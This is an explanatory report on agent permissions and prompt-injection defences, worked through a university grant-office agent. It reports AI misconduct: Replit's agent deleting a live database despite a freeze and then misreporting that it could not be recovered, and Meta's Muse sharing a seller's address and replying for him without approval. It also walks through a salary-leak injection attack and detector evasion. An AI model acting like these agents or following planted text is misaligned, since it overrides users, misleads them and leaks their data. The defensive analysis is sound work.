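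Vendors have moved faster, and NIST reports that many are building registries of agents, credentials, delegation and policy management. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents identities in the same directory as staff accounts, and Okta's Cross App Access builds on the Identity Assertion grant. IBM's *Gestión de identidades con IA agéntica*, a Spanish-language page for its Verify product, lists a unique identity for each agent, limited-scope tokens, policy checks on every tool call, signed logs and instant revocation.

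These are vendors' descriptions of their own products, and the results depend on the applications the agent connects to. Revocation, for example, is instant only in a system that checks each call. An identity product may also issue a token that names both parties, but the finance system receiving it may read only the first of them.

### From registration to removal

To keep track of agents and their access, the six agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys or certificates and that operators keep a trusted registry of agents. They also recommend that operators compare the registry with the agents running and deny access to any that are not listed. NIST notes that agents on people's own computers are hard to include in a central record.

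For the grant agent, the entry might state its purpose, the systems and scopes it uses, the other agents it may call, its owner and the date its access ends. The owner is responsible for the agent's continued existence and settings, and need not be the officer who delegates a particular task, so the university should handle their departures differently. An officer's delegations should end when she leaves. If the owner leaves, the university should appoint a new owner or suspend the agent, even if every officer who uses it is still there.

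A periodic review can compare the agent's permissions with what it has done. If the agent has not used the personnel system's contract functions in six months, the university can remove its access to them, and probably should if nobody can explain why the agent needs it. An end date also removes access that an office has forgotten to switch off. If the grant agent's access ends with the funding round, an office that still needs it has to ask for a renewal.

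To remove an agent, the university has to remove its account, revoke its refresh tokens, delete its API keys, disconnect the vendor's service and withdraw any access that partners granted. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), one of the standards that the NCCoE is considering, can be used to create, update and revoke agents' identities across several systems, but only those that support it. The university has to use its register to identify the others, so it should close the agent's entry there last, once someone has confirmed that the old credentials no longer work.

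## Setting what an agent may read, change and send

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a browser-based platform for writing and running software. He had told the agent to change nothing more without his approval. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

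The freeze was only a sentence in the text the model received. The agent could still access the database, which was used for both development and live data, so a command run during development could reach real records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced two measures in response: automatic separation of development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Either would have protected the live data regardless of what text the model produced.

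An instruction affects how likely a model is to request an action, but a permission determines whether the request has any effect. Newer models still need permissions. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Instructions remain useful for things that software cannot easily check, such as the tone of an email to a partner.

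### From tools to time limits

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, uses the term "excessive agency" for agents that can do more damage than their job justifies. It lists three causes. *Excessive functionality* means the agent has tools it does not need, such as a mailbox connector that can delete messages when the agent only has to read them. *Excessive permissions* means a tool has more access to the system behind it than the job requires, as when the grant agent's finance login gives access to every department's budgets. *Excessive autonomy* means the agent can take a high-impact action, such as submitting an application, without anyone confirming it.

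A deployer can avoid most of this by making five choices in order, starting with which tools the agent gets. If the grant agent has no tool that deletes messages, and no other access to the mailbox, a misread instruction cannot make it delete any. But a short tool list is not enough. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks (the software kits developers use to build agents) and found that they control which tools exist but do not by default check whether each call is authorised. An agent with a tool for editing budgets could therefore edit any budget its account can open, unless the deployer adds a check.

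The next choice is which records each tool can reach. The personnel tool could be limited to three researchers' salaries instead of the whole staff list. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also limiting how much data a tool returns to the model and removing sensitive fields. The personnel tool could then return a researcher's annual cost without her bank details or sickness record.

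Operations come third, and it helps to separate reading, proposing, applying and sending. A budget change that an agent proposes doesn't affect the live record until an officer accepts it. If the agent applies the change directly, the finance office can usually reverse it, but nobody can reliably reverse an email once it has left the university. Some connectors bundle all these operations into one tool with a name like "manage email", so the deployer has to find a narrower connector or add a program that passes only some requests to the existing one.

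The deployer then limits the arguments, the details of a call such as the recipient, amount or file. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that the same email tool is legitimate when the task is to send Alice an update but dangerous when the task is only to summarise unread mail. For the grant agent, the risk of sending email depends mostly on who receives it and what is attached.

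Finally, the deployer decides how long the access lasts. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes the authorisation of each call from least privilege over the whole life of a grant. An agent preparing a budget might make only proper salary lookups, yet keep its access for months after the budget is finished. Expiring tokens help, but somebody still has to match the expiry date to the task.

### Dividing duties and containing damage

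Accountants have long arranged sensitive transactions so that no one person can complete them alone, a practice called separation of duties. In the grant office, the agent could prepare the application and an officer could submit it from an account the agent cannot use. The officer then has a reason to look at the application, and a mistake by the agent reaches the funder only if she misses it.

Splitting a job between two agents does not necessarily limit what they can do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions spread across several agents in an organisation can combine. Suppose one university agent can add suppliers and another can approve small invoices. Each has modest access, but if the first can send requests to the second, together they can pay almost anyone. An administrator who reviews the agents one at a time will miss this, so the review has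 to consider their permissions together.

A sandbox is more useful where nobody can list the acceptable actions in advance, as with a command line. If the grant agent's sandbox holds only copies of the budget templates, a script that overwrites every file there does no lasting damage. Masad's separation of databases works similarly, since development work no longer touches the records that customers depend on. A sandbox does not prevent an officer from later copying a wrong figure from it into the real budget.

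### Writing a rule and tracing a call

The simplest permission rules are three lists of tools: those the agent may use freely, those that need a person's approval, and those it may not use at all. An administrator can read these lists in a minute. But they don't cover a tool's arguments, such as an email's recipient, so an office that wants its agent to email a partner must either approve every message or let the agent email anyone.

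Programmable policies fill this gap. The system that Shi and colleagues built, called Progent, sits between the agent and its tools and compares each call with rules about the tool's name and arguments. In readable pseudo-code, a similar policy for the grant agent's email might be:

```
FORBID send_email
    IF any attachment comes from the personnel system

ALLOW send_email
    IF every recipient is one of the six partner contacts
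    AND the only attachment is this application's draft budget
    AND the message uses the office's standard text

OTHERWISE block the call and return:
    "Only the six partner contacts may receive this draft."
```

Suppose a partner replies that the draft should also go to its new accountant, and the model requests an email to the partner's contact and the accountant with the draft attached:

1. The checker picks out the rules for `send_email` and starts with the one that forbids. The attachment came from the finance system, so that rule does not apply.
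2. The checker moves to the rule that allows. The attachment and the text both pass, but the accountant is not one of the six contacts, so the condition on recipients fails.
3. No other rule covers the call. The checker blocks it and returns the message to the model as the tool's result.
4. The model can now request the email without the accountant, or ask the officer to add him to the list.

The checker never reads the partner's email, so a persuasive email cannot change the result. For the same reason, the checker cannot establish whether the accountant is genuine, so the officer has to. Without the condition on standard text, the model could type three salaries into the body of an email that passed every other test.

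Writing such rules for each task would take an office a lot of time, so in Progent a language model writes them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by proof, then checks whether the revised rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. The revision needs approval if they would, and otherwise takes effect at once. In tests by Shi and colleagues, only 6% of revisions widened the agent's permissions. An organisation can also set fixed rules that take priority over those for the task. For example, a university could forbid every agent to export salary files, and the grant office's rules could not override this.

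Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that include planted text meant to redirect the agent. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In that test the software automatically approved every change that widened the agent's permissions, so the drop came mainly from the rules that the model wrote and from blocking by default. The share was 2.5% when the initial rules were left unchanged, and zero when a person reviewed every rule and every widening.

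*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that malicious text in a tool's result could lead Progent to loosen its rules. The solver's check answers the second objection if somebody reads the approval requests or the deployer sets Progent to refuse them all, though refusing them all can also block access that the task needs. Progent also cannot stop harm that an agent does within the permissions its task needs, such as emailing the right partner a wrong salary. It does not cover agents that work by clicking on a screen, so it would not help with the funder's portal.

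### Computing the smallest grant

An administrator who connects an agent to an email or calendar service usually has to choose among the OAuth scopes that the service offers. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe software that makes this choice automatically. It reads the service's documentation to find out which operations each scope allows. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make, and a solver chooses scopes so as to

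minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s), so that at least one chosen scope covers each planned call,

where x(s) is 1 if the solver chooses scope s and 0 if it does not, and cost(s) depends on the number of operations that s allows. Taking the narrowest scope for each call separately would not always give the best answer, because services offer several scopes for the same call. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. The user then allows the result once, for the session or permanently, or refuses it.

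Zhu and colleagues applied this method to connectors in ChatGPT and Claude and found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra scopes allowed it to modify and delete messages, although the interface advertised only reading. These results date from December 2025, and the companies may have narrowed the connectors' permissions since.

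However, it is not always clear which set of permissions is "smallest". Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. An agent can use either of two grants to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. The other is Google's read-only option, but it allows 565 operations across 27 services. Neither grant includes all the operations in the other. A solver that counts operations, as MiniScope does, would select the grant that can change data.

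Xu found no single smallest grant for about 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches Microsoft 365, and for about 3% of Google tasks. Xu generated these tasks from the tables, so the figures do not measure how often an office would meet the problem. Six AI models chose among grants that Xu had listed, and in 22% of 1,708 decisions they picked one that another option matched or beat on every measure of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That seems right for a grant office, which might accept broad read-only access to budgets but not to a system that holds salaries.

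### What researchers propose and what products offer

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and then tried five commercial agents. The proposals date from 2024 to 2026. Twelve were preprints, eight had passed peer review and one was an open-source program without a paper. Roesner co-wrote two of them. The survey classifies each system by how the user states a policy, how the software derives its internal rules from that, and how it detects violations:

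| Stage | Approaches, from least user control to most |
|---|---|
| Stating the policy | No means of doing so; ordinary language; security labels on data; a choice from fixed options; structured rules; any program the user writes |
| Deriving the internal rules | No use of the user's input; a model predicts them from the request; a model translates the user's stated policy; ordinary software translates it; the software uses the policy exactly as written |
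| Detecting violations | Reliance on the agent to comply; checks by outside tools; a second model's judgement; checking code that a model writes for each request; checking code that a model writes once from the policy; automatic checks without AI; the user's own decision each time |

Suppose an officer types "only email our partners", a model turns this into a rule, and ordinary software checks each outgoing email against it. The software is dependable, but if the model's rule wrongly includes last year's partners, the software will allow emails to them every time. The officer might notice the mistake if they could see the resulting list of addresses.

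Twelve of the proposals make a policy easier to state, eleven base their rules on formal methods, and twelve enforce their rules deterministically, so that the same call under the same rules always gets the same result. None fully does all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and none includes a proof that its enforcement code is correct. A grant office could borrow ideas from this research, but installing one of these systems would not be enough.

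For the commercial agents, Michael and Roesner created test accounts, granted access to a Gmail account or a folder, asked for tasks under each available setting, and then tried to withdraw the access. They ran these tests in late May and early June 2026:

| Product | What Michael and Roesner observed |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | It asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, with no way to approve in advance |
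| ChatGPT, agent mode | It offered no permission settings for its remote browser, and opened Gmail there without asking |
| Codex | It asked by default; the user could switch on an automated reviewer, but only for a whole session |
| Claude | Under the setting "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft |
| Claude Cowork | The user could not withdraw a session's access to a folder within the app, and an old session kept that access when reopened |

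Michael and Roesner conclude that these products tend towards extremes, either prompting users frequently or relying on automated review that users can barely see or control. They tested only five agents from two companies, and the products' internal workings are closed. They also tested the products as individual users, so their findings show little about the controls that an organisation's administrator may have.

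Any of this behaviour may have changed since. The most likely to have changed is Claude's approval of email drafts without prompting the user, which Michael and Roesner could still reproduce in July and reported to Anthropic on 2 July. Anthropic may also have added a way to withdraw Cowork's folder access, and OpenAI may have added settings to agent mode or finer control over the reviewer in Codex. A deployer can check the draft behaviour in a few minutes by choosing "Needs approval", asking for a draft and seeing whether a prompt appears.

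### When an agent combines what it can read

In September 2026 a Toronto technology reviewer, Matt Robb, let Meta's new consumer agent, Muse, sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse, without Robb's knowledge, agreed a sale, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, replied "Yep, I'm here!" from his account. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, adds that Robb had entered the address as the pickup location but never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers.

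It was reasonable for a selling agent to read the address and to message buyers. The setup lacked a rule on arguments, such as one that held any message containing the address until Robb had approved the buyer. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that Robb instead told Muse not to agree a pickup without checking with him. This is another instruction, so it has the same weakness as Lemkin's freeze.

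An agent can also do harm without sending anything to an outsider. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*, which carries reporting by Reuters, describes a Meta employee whose Muse assistant reminded her to answer her sister's message on the messaging app Signal. She did not recall granting it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Meta said the cases Reuters raised were isolated incidents and that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026) reports that Muse used an Amazon shipping address to work out where a user's family lived.

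In the grant office, the shared mailbox might contain a message in which a researcher mentions hospital appointments on Tuesdays, and the personnel system might show that her hours fall from March. If an officer asks the agent why the budget includes less of the researcher's time in the spring, the agent could combine the two and disclose an illness in its answer. The officer might have been entitled to open both records, but would probably never have searched years of email to connect them, which an agent can do in seconds.

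Even read-only access can therefore be risky. The office can reduce this risk by letting the agent see only the messages filed under the current application, having the personnel tool return a cost instead of a record, and starting the agent on each application without the history of the previous one.

### A permission table for the grant office

The table below applies these choices to the task from the previous section, in which the agent drafts a budget for one application and sends it to six partners for comment. The software blocks anything the table does not list.

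| System | May read | May change or send freely | Needs an officer's approval | Blocked outright | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | Messages filed under this application | Draft replies | Filing a new message under the application | Deleting, forwarding | At submission |
| Call folder | The funder's call and budget templates | Nothing | Nothing | Editing the originals | At submission |
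| Personnel system | Annual cost of three named researchers | Nothing | Cost of another researcher | Contracts, leave, bank details | When the officer accepts the budget |
| Finance system | Cost rates and this application's budget | This application's draft budget | Reopening a budget the officer has accepted | Other budgets; final approval | When the officer accepts the budget |
| Outgoing email | The six partner contacts | The draft budget, with standard text | Other wording or another recipient | Attachments from the personnel system | When the comment period closes |
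| Funder's portal | This application's form | Form fields, saved as a draft | Nothing | Submitting | At submission |
| Budget-checking agent | Its report | The draft and the call, for reading only | Nothing | Salary records, email | At the end of each check |
| Command line | Copies of the templates | Files in one working folder | Nothing | Network access | At the end of each run |
| Partner list and permission rules | The partner list | Nothing | Nothing | Editing either | At submission |

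The last row is easy to forget, but the email rule depends on the partner list, so an agent that could edit the list could give itself permission to email anyone. The portal row is the hardest to enforce because the agent uses the portal through a browser. The safest arrangement is an account that can save the form but not submit it. If the funder offers no such account, the agent could prepare the answers in a document for the officer to paste in.

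Some of the officer's approvals in the table may be unnecessary, and a few of the actions now allowed without approval may need it. The office can adjust the table after seeing the calls from one funding round.

### What tight limits cost

Rules sometimes block calls that the task needs. If the rules wrongly block one legitimate call in 200, and an application takes 50 such calls, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%, assuming the refusals are independent. The agent can often get round a refusal or ask for help, but some applications will stop overnight and wait for an officer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging permission systems by their false denials, delays and burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent.

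Finer rules can reduce the number of failed tasks. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that removes whole tools before a task starts, and found that agents completed fewer tasks with the cruder defence, which also let more attacks through. Shlomov and colleagues found that their policy system raised one model's success rate on IBM's 26 back-office tasks from 49% to 82%. But much of that gain came from guidance on which tools to use and in what order, and IBM was testing its own product, so the result is weak evidence that restrictions alone improve an agent's work.

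Asking a person whenever the agent needs more access avoids some failures but interrupts that person. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests under MiniScope and found that 18% to 60% of the requests led to a confirmation prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Real officers might behave differently, particularly near a deadline, when choosing "always allow" is the quickest way to finish the budget.

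The rules also need upkeep, which can easily take longer than writing them. When a partner changes its finance contact, a funder redesigns its portal, or a vendor renames a tool, a rule that worked last month can block the wrong thing. New components also bring their own access. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent, and confirmed that 6,590, nearly one in ten, had more privilege than their tasks required. Someone in the grant office who understands both the software and grant budgets has to check each addition before the agent uses it.

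## Instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages

Permission rules limit what a misled agent can do, but they don't stop anyone from misleading it. The grant agent has to read mail from people the university has never dealt with, and any of them could attempt a prompt injection.

The programmer Simon Willison named the attack prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Sending the command and the data to the database separately reliably prevents SQL injection. Language models have no equivalent defence because, as Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, everything a model receives ends up in a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes. The harness can mark where the officer's request ends and a partner's email begins, and developers train models to respect the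 difference, but these measures only make a model less likely to obey planted text.

Agents often need to follow instructions in documents, so clearer marking would not solve the problem. The officer wants the agent to follow an instruction in the funder's call to give costs in euros, but a request in a partner's form to send the budget to a new address looks much the same. Whether the agent should follow that request depends on who wrote it and what the officer would want, and the model cannot reliably infer either from the text.

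Vague requests carry more risk than precise ones. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) grouped the tasks in AgentDojo by how much the user had left to outside content. When the user had told the agent to do whatever a document or web page said, a standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases. The rates for the two groups of more precisely worded tasks were 63.9% and 43.3%. An officer who types "deal with this week's partner emails" is therefore taking a bigger risk than one who types "copy the staff costs from this form into the draft".

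### From one email to a leak

Suppose the grant agent can read the whole shared mailbox, look up any salary and email any address. An attack could then go as follows:

1. Someone posing as a partner's finance contact emails a budget form to the shared mailbox. The form contains planted text where an officer is unlikely to see it.
2. The agent makes its nightly check. The harness opens the form and adds its contents, including the planted text, to what the model receives.
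3. The model's next reply contains a request for the salaries of a whole research group. The agent has permission to read salaries, so the personnel system returns them.
4. The following reply contains a request to email those salaries to an outside address. The mail connector accepts any recipient and sends the message.
5. The agent goes back to the budget. In the morning the officer finds a finished draft and a closing message that doesn't mention the salaries.

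The attacker needed no password, and nobody at the university clicked on anything.

The security firm Aim Security demonstrated a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office suite, and published the flaw in June 2025 under the name EchoLeak. The attacker only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and text in the email could make it put internal information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then fetched the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. Aim had worded the email as if it were meant for the employee, which got it past Microsoft's injection detector. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

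EchoLeak did not need a tool for sending email, so an administrator who checked only Copilot's list of tools could easily have missed how data might get out. Willison observes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by closing the route the stolen data took. This stops that attack, but the model remains as easy to mislead as before.

### Two tests for a design

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into handing over the data, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. An ordinary email connector can supply all three by itself, since it can read private messages, receive mail from strangers and send replies.

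Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, it would allow an agent at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. The rule is broader than Willison's test because [C] also covers an agent that deletes records or changes a supplier's bank details without sending anything out.

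Here are two versions of the grant agent, one with the broad access in the attack above and one with the permission table from the previous section:

| Property | Broad access | Permission table |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | All mail to the shared mailbox | Messages filed under one application; the funder's portal |
| Private data | All research salaries | Annual cost of three researchers; one budget |
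| Sending and changing | Email to any address | Standard email to six partners; edits to one draft budget |

The first version fails both tests. The second is harder to classify. Its email access would pass, because Meta accepts an agent that can email only trusted recipients, but it can also edit the draft budget freely, which is a change of state.

One of the six partners could be the attacker, or could have lost control of an email account. Text planted in that partner's message might lead the agent to write a researcher's annual cost into the notes of the draft budget. The agent would then send the draft to the partner as usual, and every rule in the table would allow it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that approving a send does not prevent disclosure through another permitted path. The office could have an officer check each draft before it goes out. It could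 also use one session to read partners' mail without access to salaries, and another to handle salaries without access to the mail, as long as no free text passes from the first to the second.

Meta says that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if the user blindly confirms a warning. The rule's protection also depends on what the deployer counts as sensitive. An agent with no access to salaries could still follow instructions in a stranger's email and write to partners from the office's address, asking them to send payments to a fraudulent account.

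### Training and detectors

Training has made some models quite resistant to familiar attacks. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. A deployer can also add a detector, which scans incoming content and either removes suspicious text or flags it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a detector that adds a warning to suspicious content before the model receives it.

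Neither training nor a detector guarantees protection, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until something works. Ma and colleagues automated this by having a language model rewrite each attack over six rounds, given only the success rates of earlier versions. The detector PIGuard had stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. With another filter, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Results also depend on the model being protected. With PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose only to 4.6%. These models are all fairly small, and the attacker had limited information and only six rounds of rewriting. Ma and colleagues cite other research in which attackers with full knowledge of the defence and a lot of computing power achieved success rates above 90% against many published defences.

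Detectors also remove harmless content that the agent needs. PIGuard and a similar product, ProtectAI, cut the share of tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model, even when there was no attack.

Willison says a detector that catches 95% of attacks fails by the standards of web security, because attackers can try again. An attacker could easily send 20 emails to a shared mailbox. If each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

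### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one model turns the user's request into a short program that sets which tools to use and in what order. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted content but cannot change the program.

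If an officer asks the grant agent to copy a partner's staff costs into the draft, the program might open the partner's form, have the quarantined model extract the figure, and write it into the budget. Text planted in the form could make the figure wrong, but it could not add a step that emails salaries to a stranger. CaMeL also records where each value came from, so a policy can block emails to addresses taken from untrusted documents.

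This is a much stronger guarantee than a detector offers, and Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they compared. It also reduced task completion the most on four of their five models. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than simple filters, because a task may involve writing a program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model. The design is least suited to requests whose steps depend on a document's contents, such as "do what the partner asks". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that fewer tasks will be lost as models get better at planning and writing code.

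### Tracking where data came from

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data and checks the labels before each tool call. One kind of label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if all its sources are, and only people who may read every source may read the result.

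In the grant office, staff in the office and the personnel department may read a salary, while the office and the partners may read the draft budget. Anything the agent derives from both would have these readers:

{office, personnel} ∩ {office, partners} = {office}

FIDES would therefore block a draft with a salary in its notes from going to the partners, which closes the gap in the permission table. But the legitimate budget also contains costs calculated from salaries, so the same rule would block it too. Someone has to decide which figures the office can release and write an exception for them.

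The trust label works in a similar way. If the planning model reads an untrusted email, everything it proposes afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy can block the model from sending or changing anything important. To avoid this, FIDES stores the email under a name and shows the planning model only that name. A quarantined model can then answer a narrow question about the contents, such as whether the partner has approved the draft, with a yes or no. Text planted in the email could still change the answer from no to yes, but it could not pass a new instruction to the planning model that way.

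Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The checks were costly. With no attack under way, the agents completed these shares of their tasks:

| Set-up | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
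| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. Its completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower on average than that of an agent without checks. Some of these failures were intended, because many banking tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file. Using a stronger model, o1, raised completion of travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so an office using a current model would probably see a smaller drop.

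FIDES may protect an office less well than the absence of successful attacks suggests. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but an office can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it wrongly labels a partner's form as trusted, the checks will let planted text through. FIDES also doesn't stop planted text from falsifying a summary that the agent then passes on. Michael and Roesner add that both CaMeL and FIDES fix their policies in the architecture, so users cannot adapt them. A later system, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES to allow some adaptation.

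Tracking the source of data may not always reduce task completion this much. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a newer system called ROPE kept attack success low and reduced the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. Four of the six researchers who ran the tests also built ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

### Recent tests of commercial agents

The most favourable recent result comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It used the versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex that were publicly available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the results were:

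| Agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with an automated reviewer (auto mode) | 0% |
| The company's latest Claude models, without the reviewer | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with an automated reviewer | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without the reviewer, so this test shows very little about how much protection auto mode adds. In Codex, the reviewer prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

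Anthropic paid for the comparison and sells one of the products, though Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. The attacks were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not adapted to any of the models tested. Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser connection, so the test excluded the safeguards in the vendors' own browser extensions. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Codex's reviewer, which could change the result.

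A score of zero does not rule out successful attacks. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. However, ten runs of one scenario are not really independent, and with only 72 independent trials the limit is about 4%. Neither figure applies to an attacker who studies the product and adapts to it.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, responded that he wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack hidden in a malicious software package. Less than three weeks later, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he claimed worked 80% of the time. The attack led Claude Code to download an archive and run code that loaded a malicious file from the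 archive. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code.

Rehberger's 80% is his own figure for one attack he developed against this product. It doesn't show how often attacks in general succeed, though an attacker needs only one that works. Both tests also involved coding agents. The grant agent may have fewer ways to run code, but it receives far more mail from strangers. The office would learn more by planting harmless test instructions in its own forms and emails and checking whether the agent acts on them.

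## How well people judge an agent's actions

Many of the safeguards described so far leave the final decision to a person. In the grant office, for example, the software holds an email to a new recipient until an officer approves it. This protects the university only if the officer reads the request, understands what approving it would do and refuses when she should.

### Approval in daily use

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. This rate does not show how carefully users read the prompts, most of which probably concern routine commands that deserve approval. If 3% of requests were harmful, a reviewer who refused only the harmful ones would approve 97% of requests, and so would a reviewer who refused 3% at random.

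How people avoid prompts is more informative. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. They can compare a plan directly with what they wanted, and they usually see it before there is any work to lose. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to improve it, so much of the 39% is probably users editing plans rather than detecting danger. Still, the rate suggests that people who approve commands with little scrutiny will read and refuse other things.

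Approval also changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of the agent's steps that users interrupted also rose, from about 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step and instead intervening when something goes wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study's text, adds that manual approval is the default setting, so part of the change may be people adjusting the product to their preferences. Part of it may also arise because people who were unhappy with the agent stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

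People can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it. An officer who sees the grant agent open the wrong budget can stop it, but nobody is watching when it checks the mailbox each night.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, of which 105 involved a weakness in the user's review. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information, with some reports counted in both groups. Careful reading would not always have helped, because some prompts show a command but not what it will do. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. The reports leave out sessions in which automatic approval did no harm, so they cannot be used to estimate how risky it is.

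### How practitioners say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, about a third skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading each request defeats the purpose of the tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

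About three-quarters of the practitioners look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Most said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%), email or other personal information (58.9%), or full administrative control of a machine (56.1%). The grant agent works largely with email and salary data, so most of these practitioners would presumably not have connected it at all.

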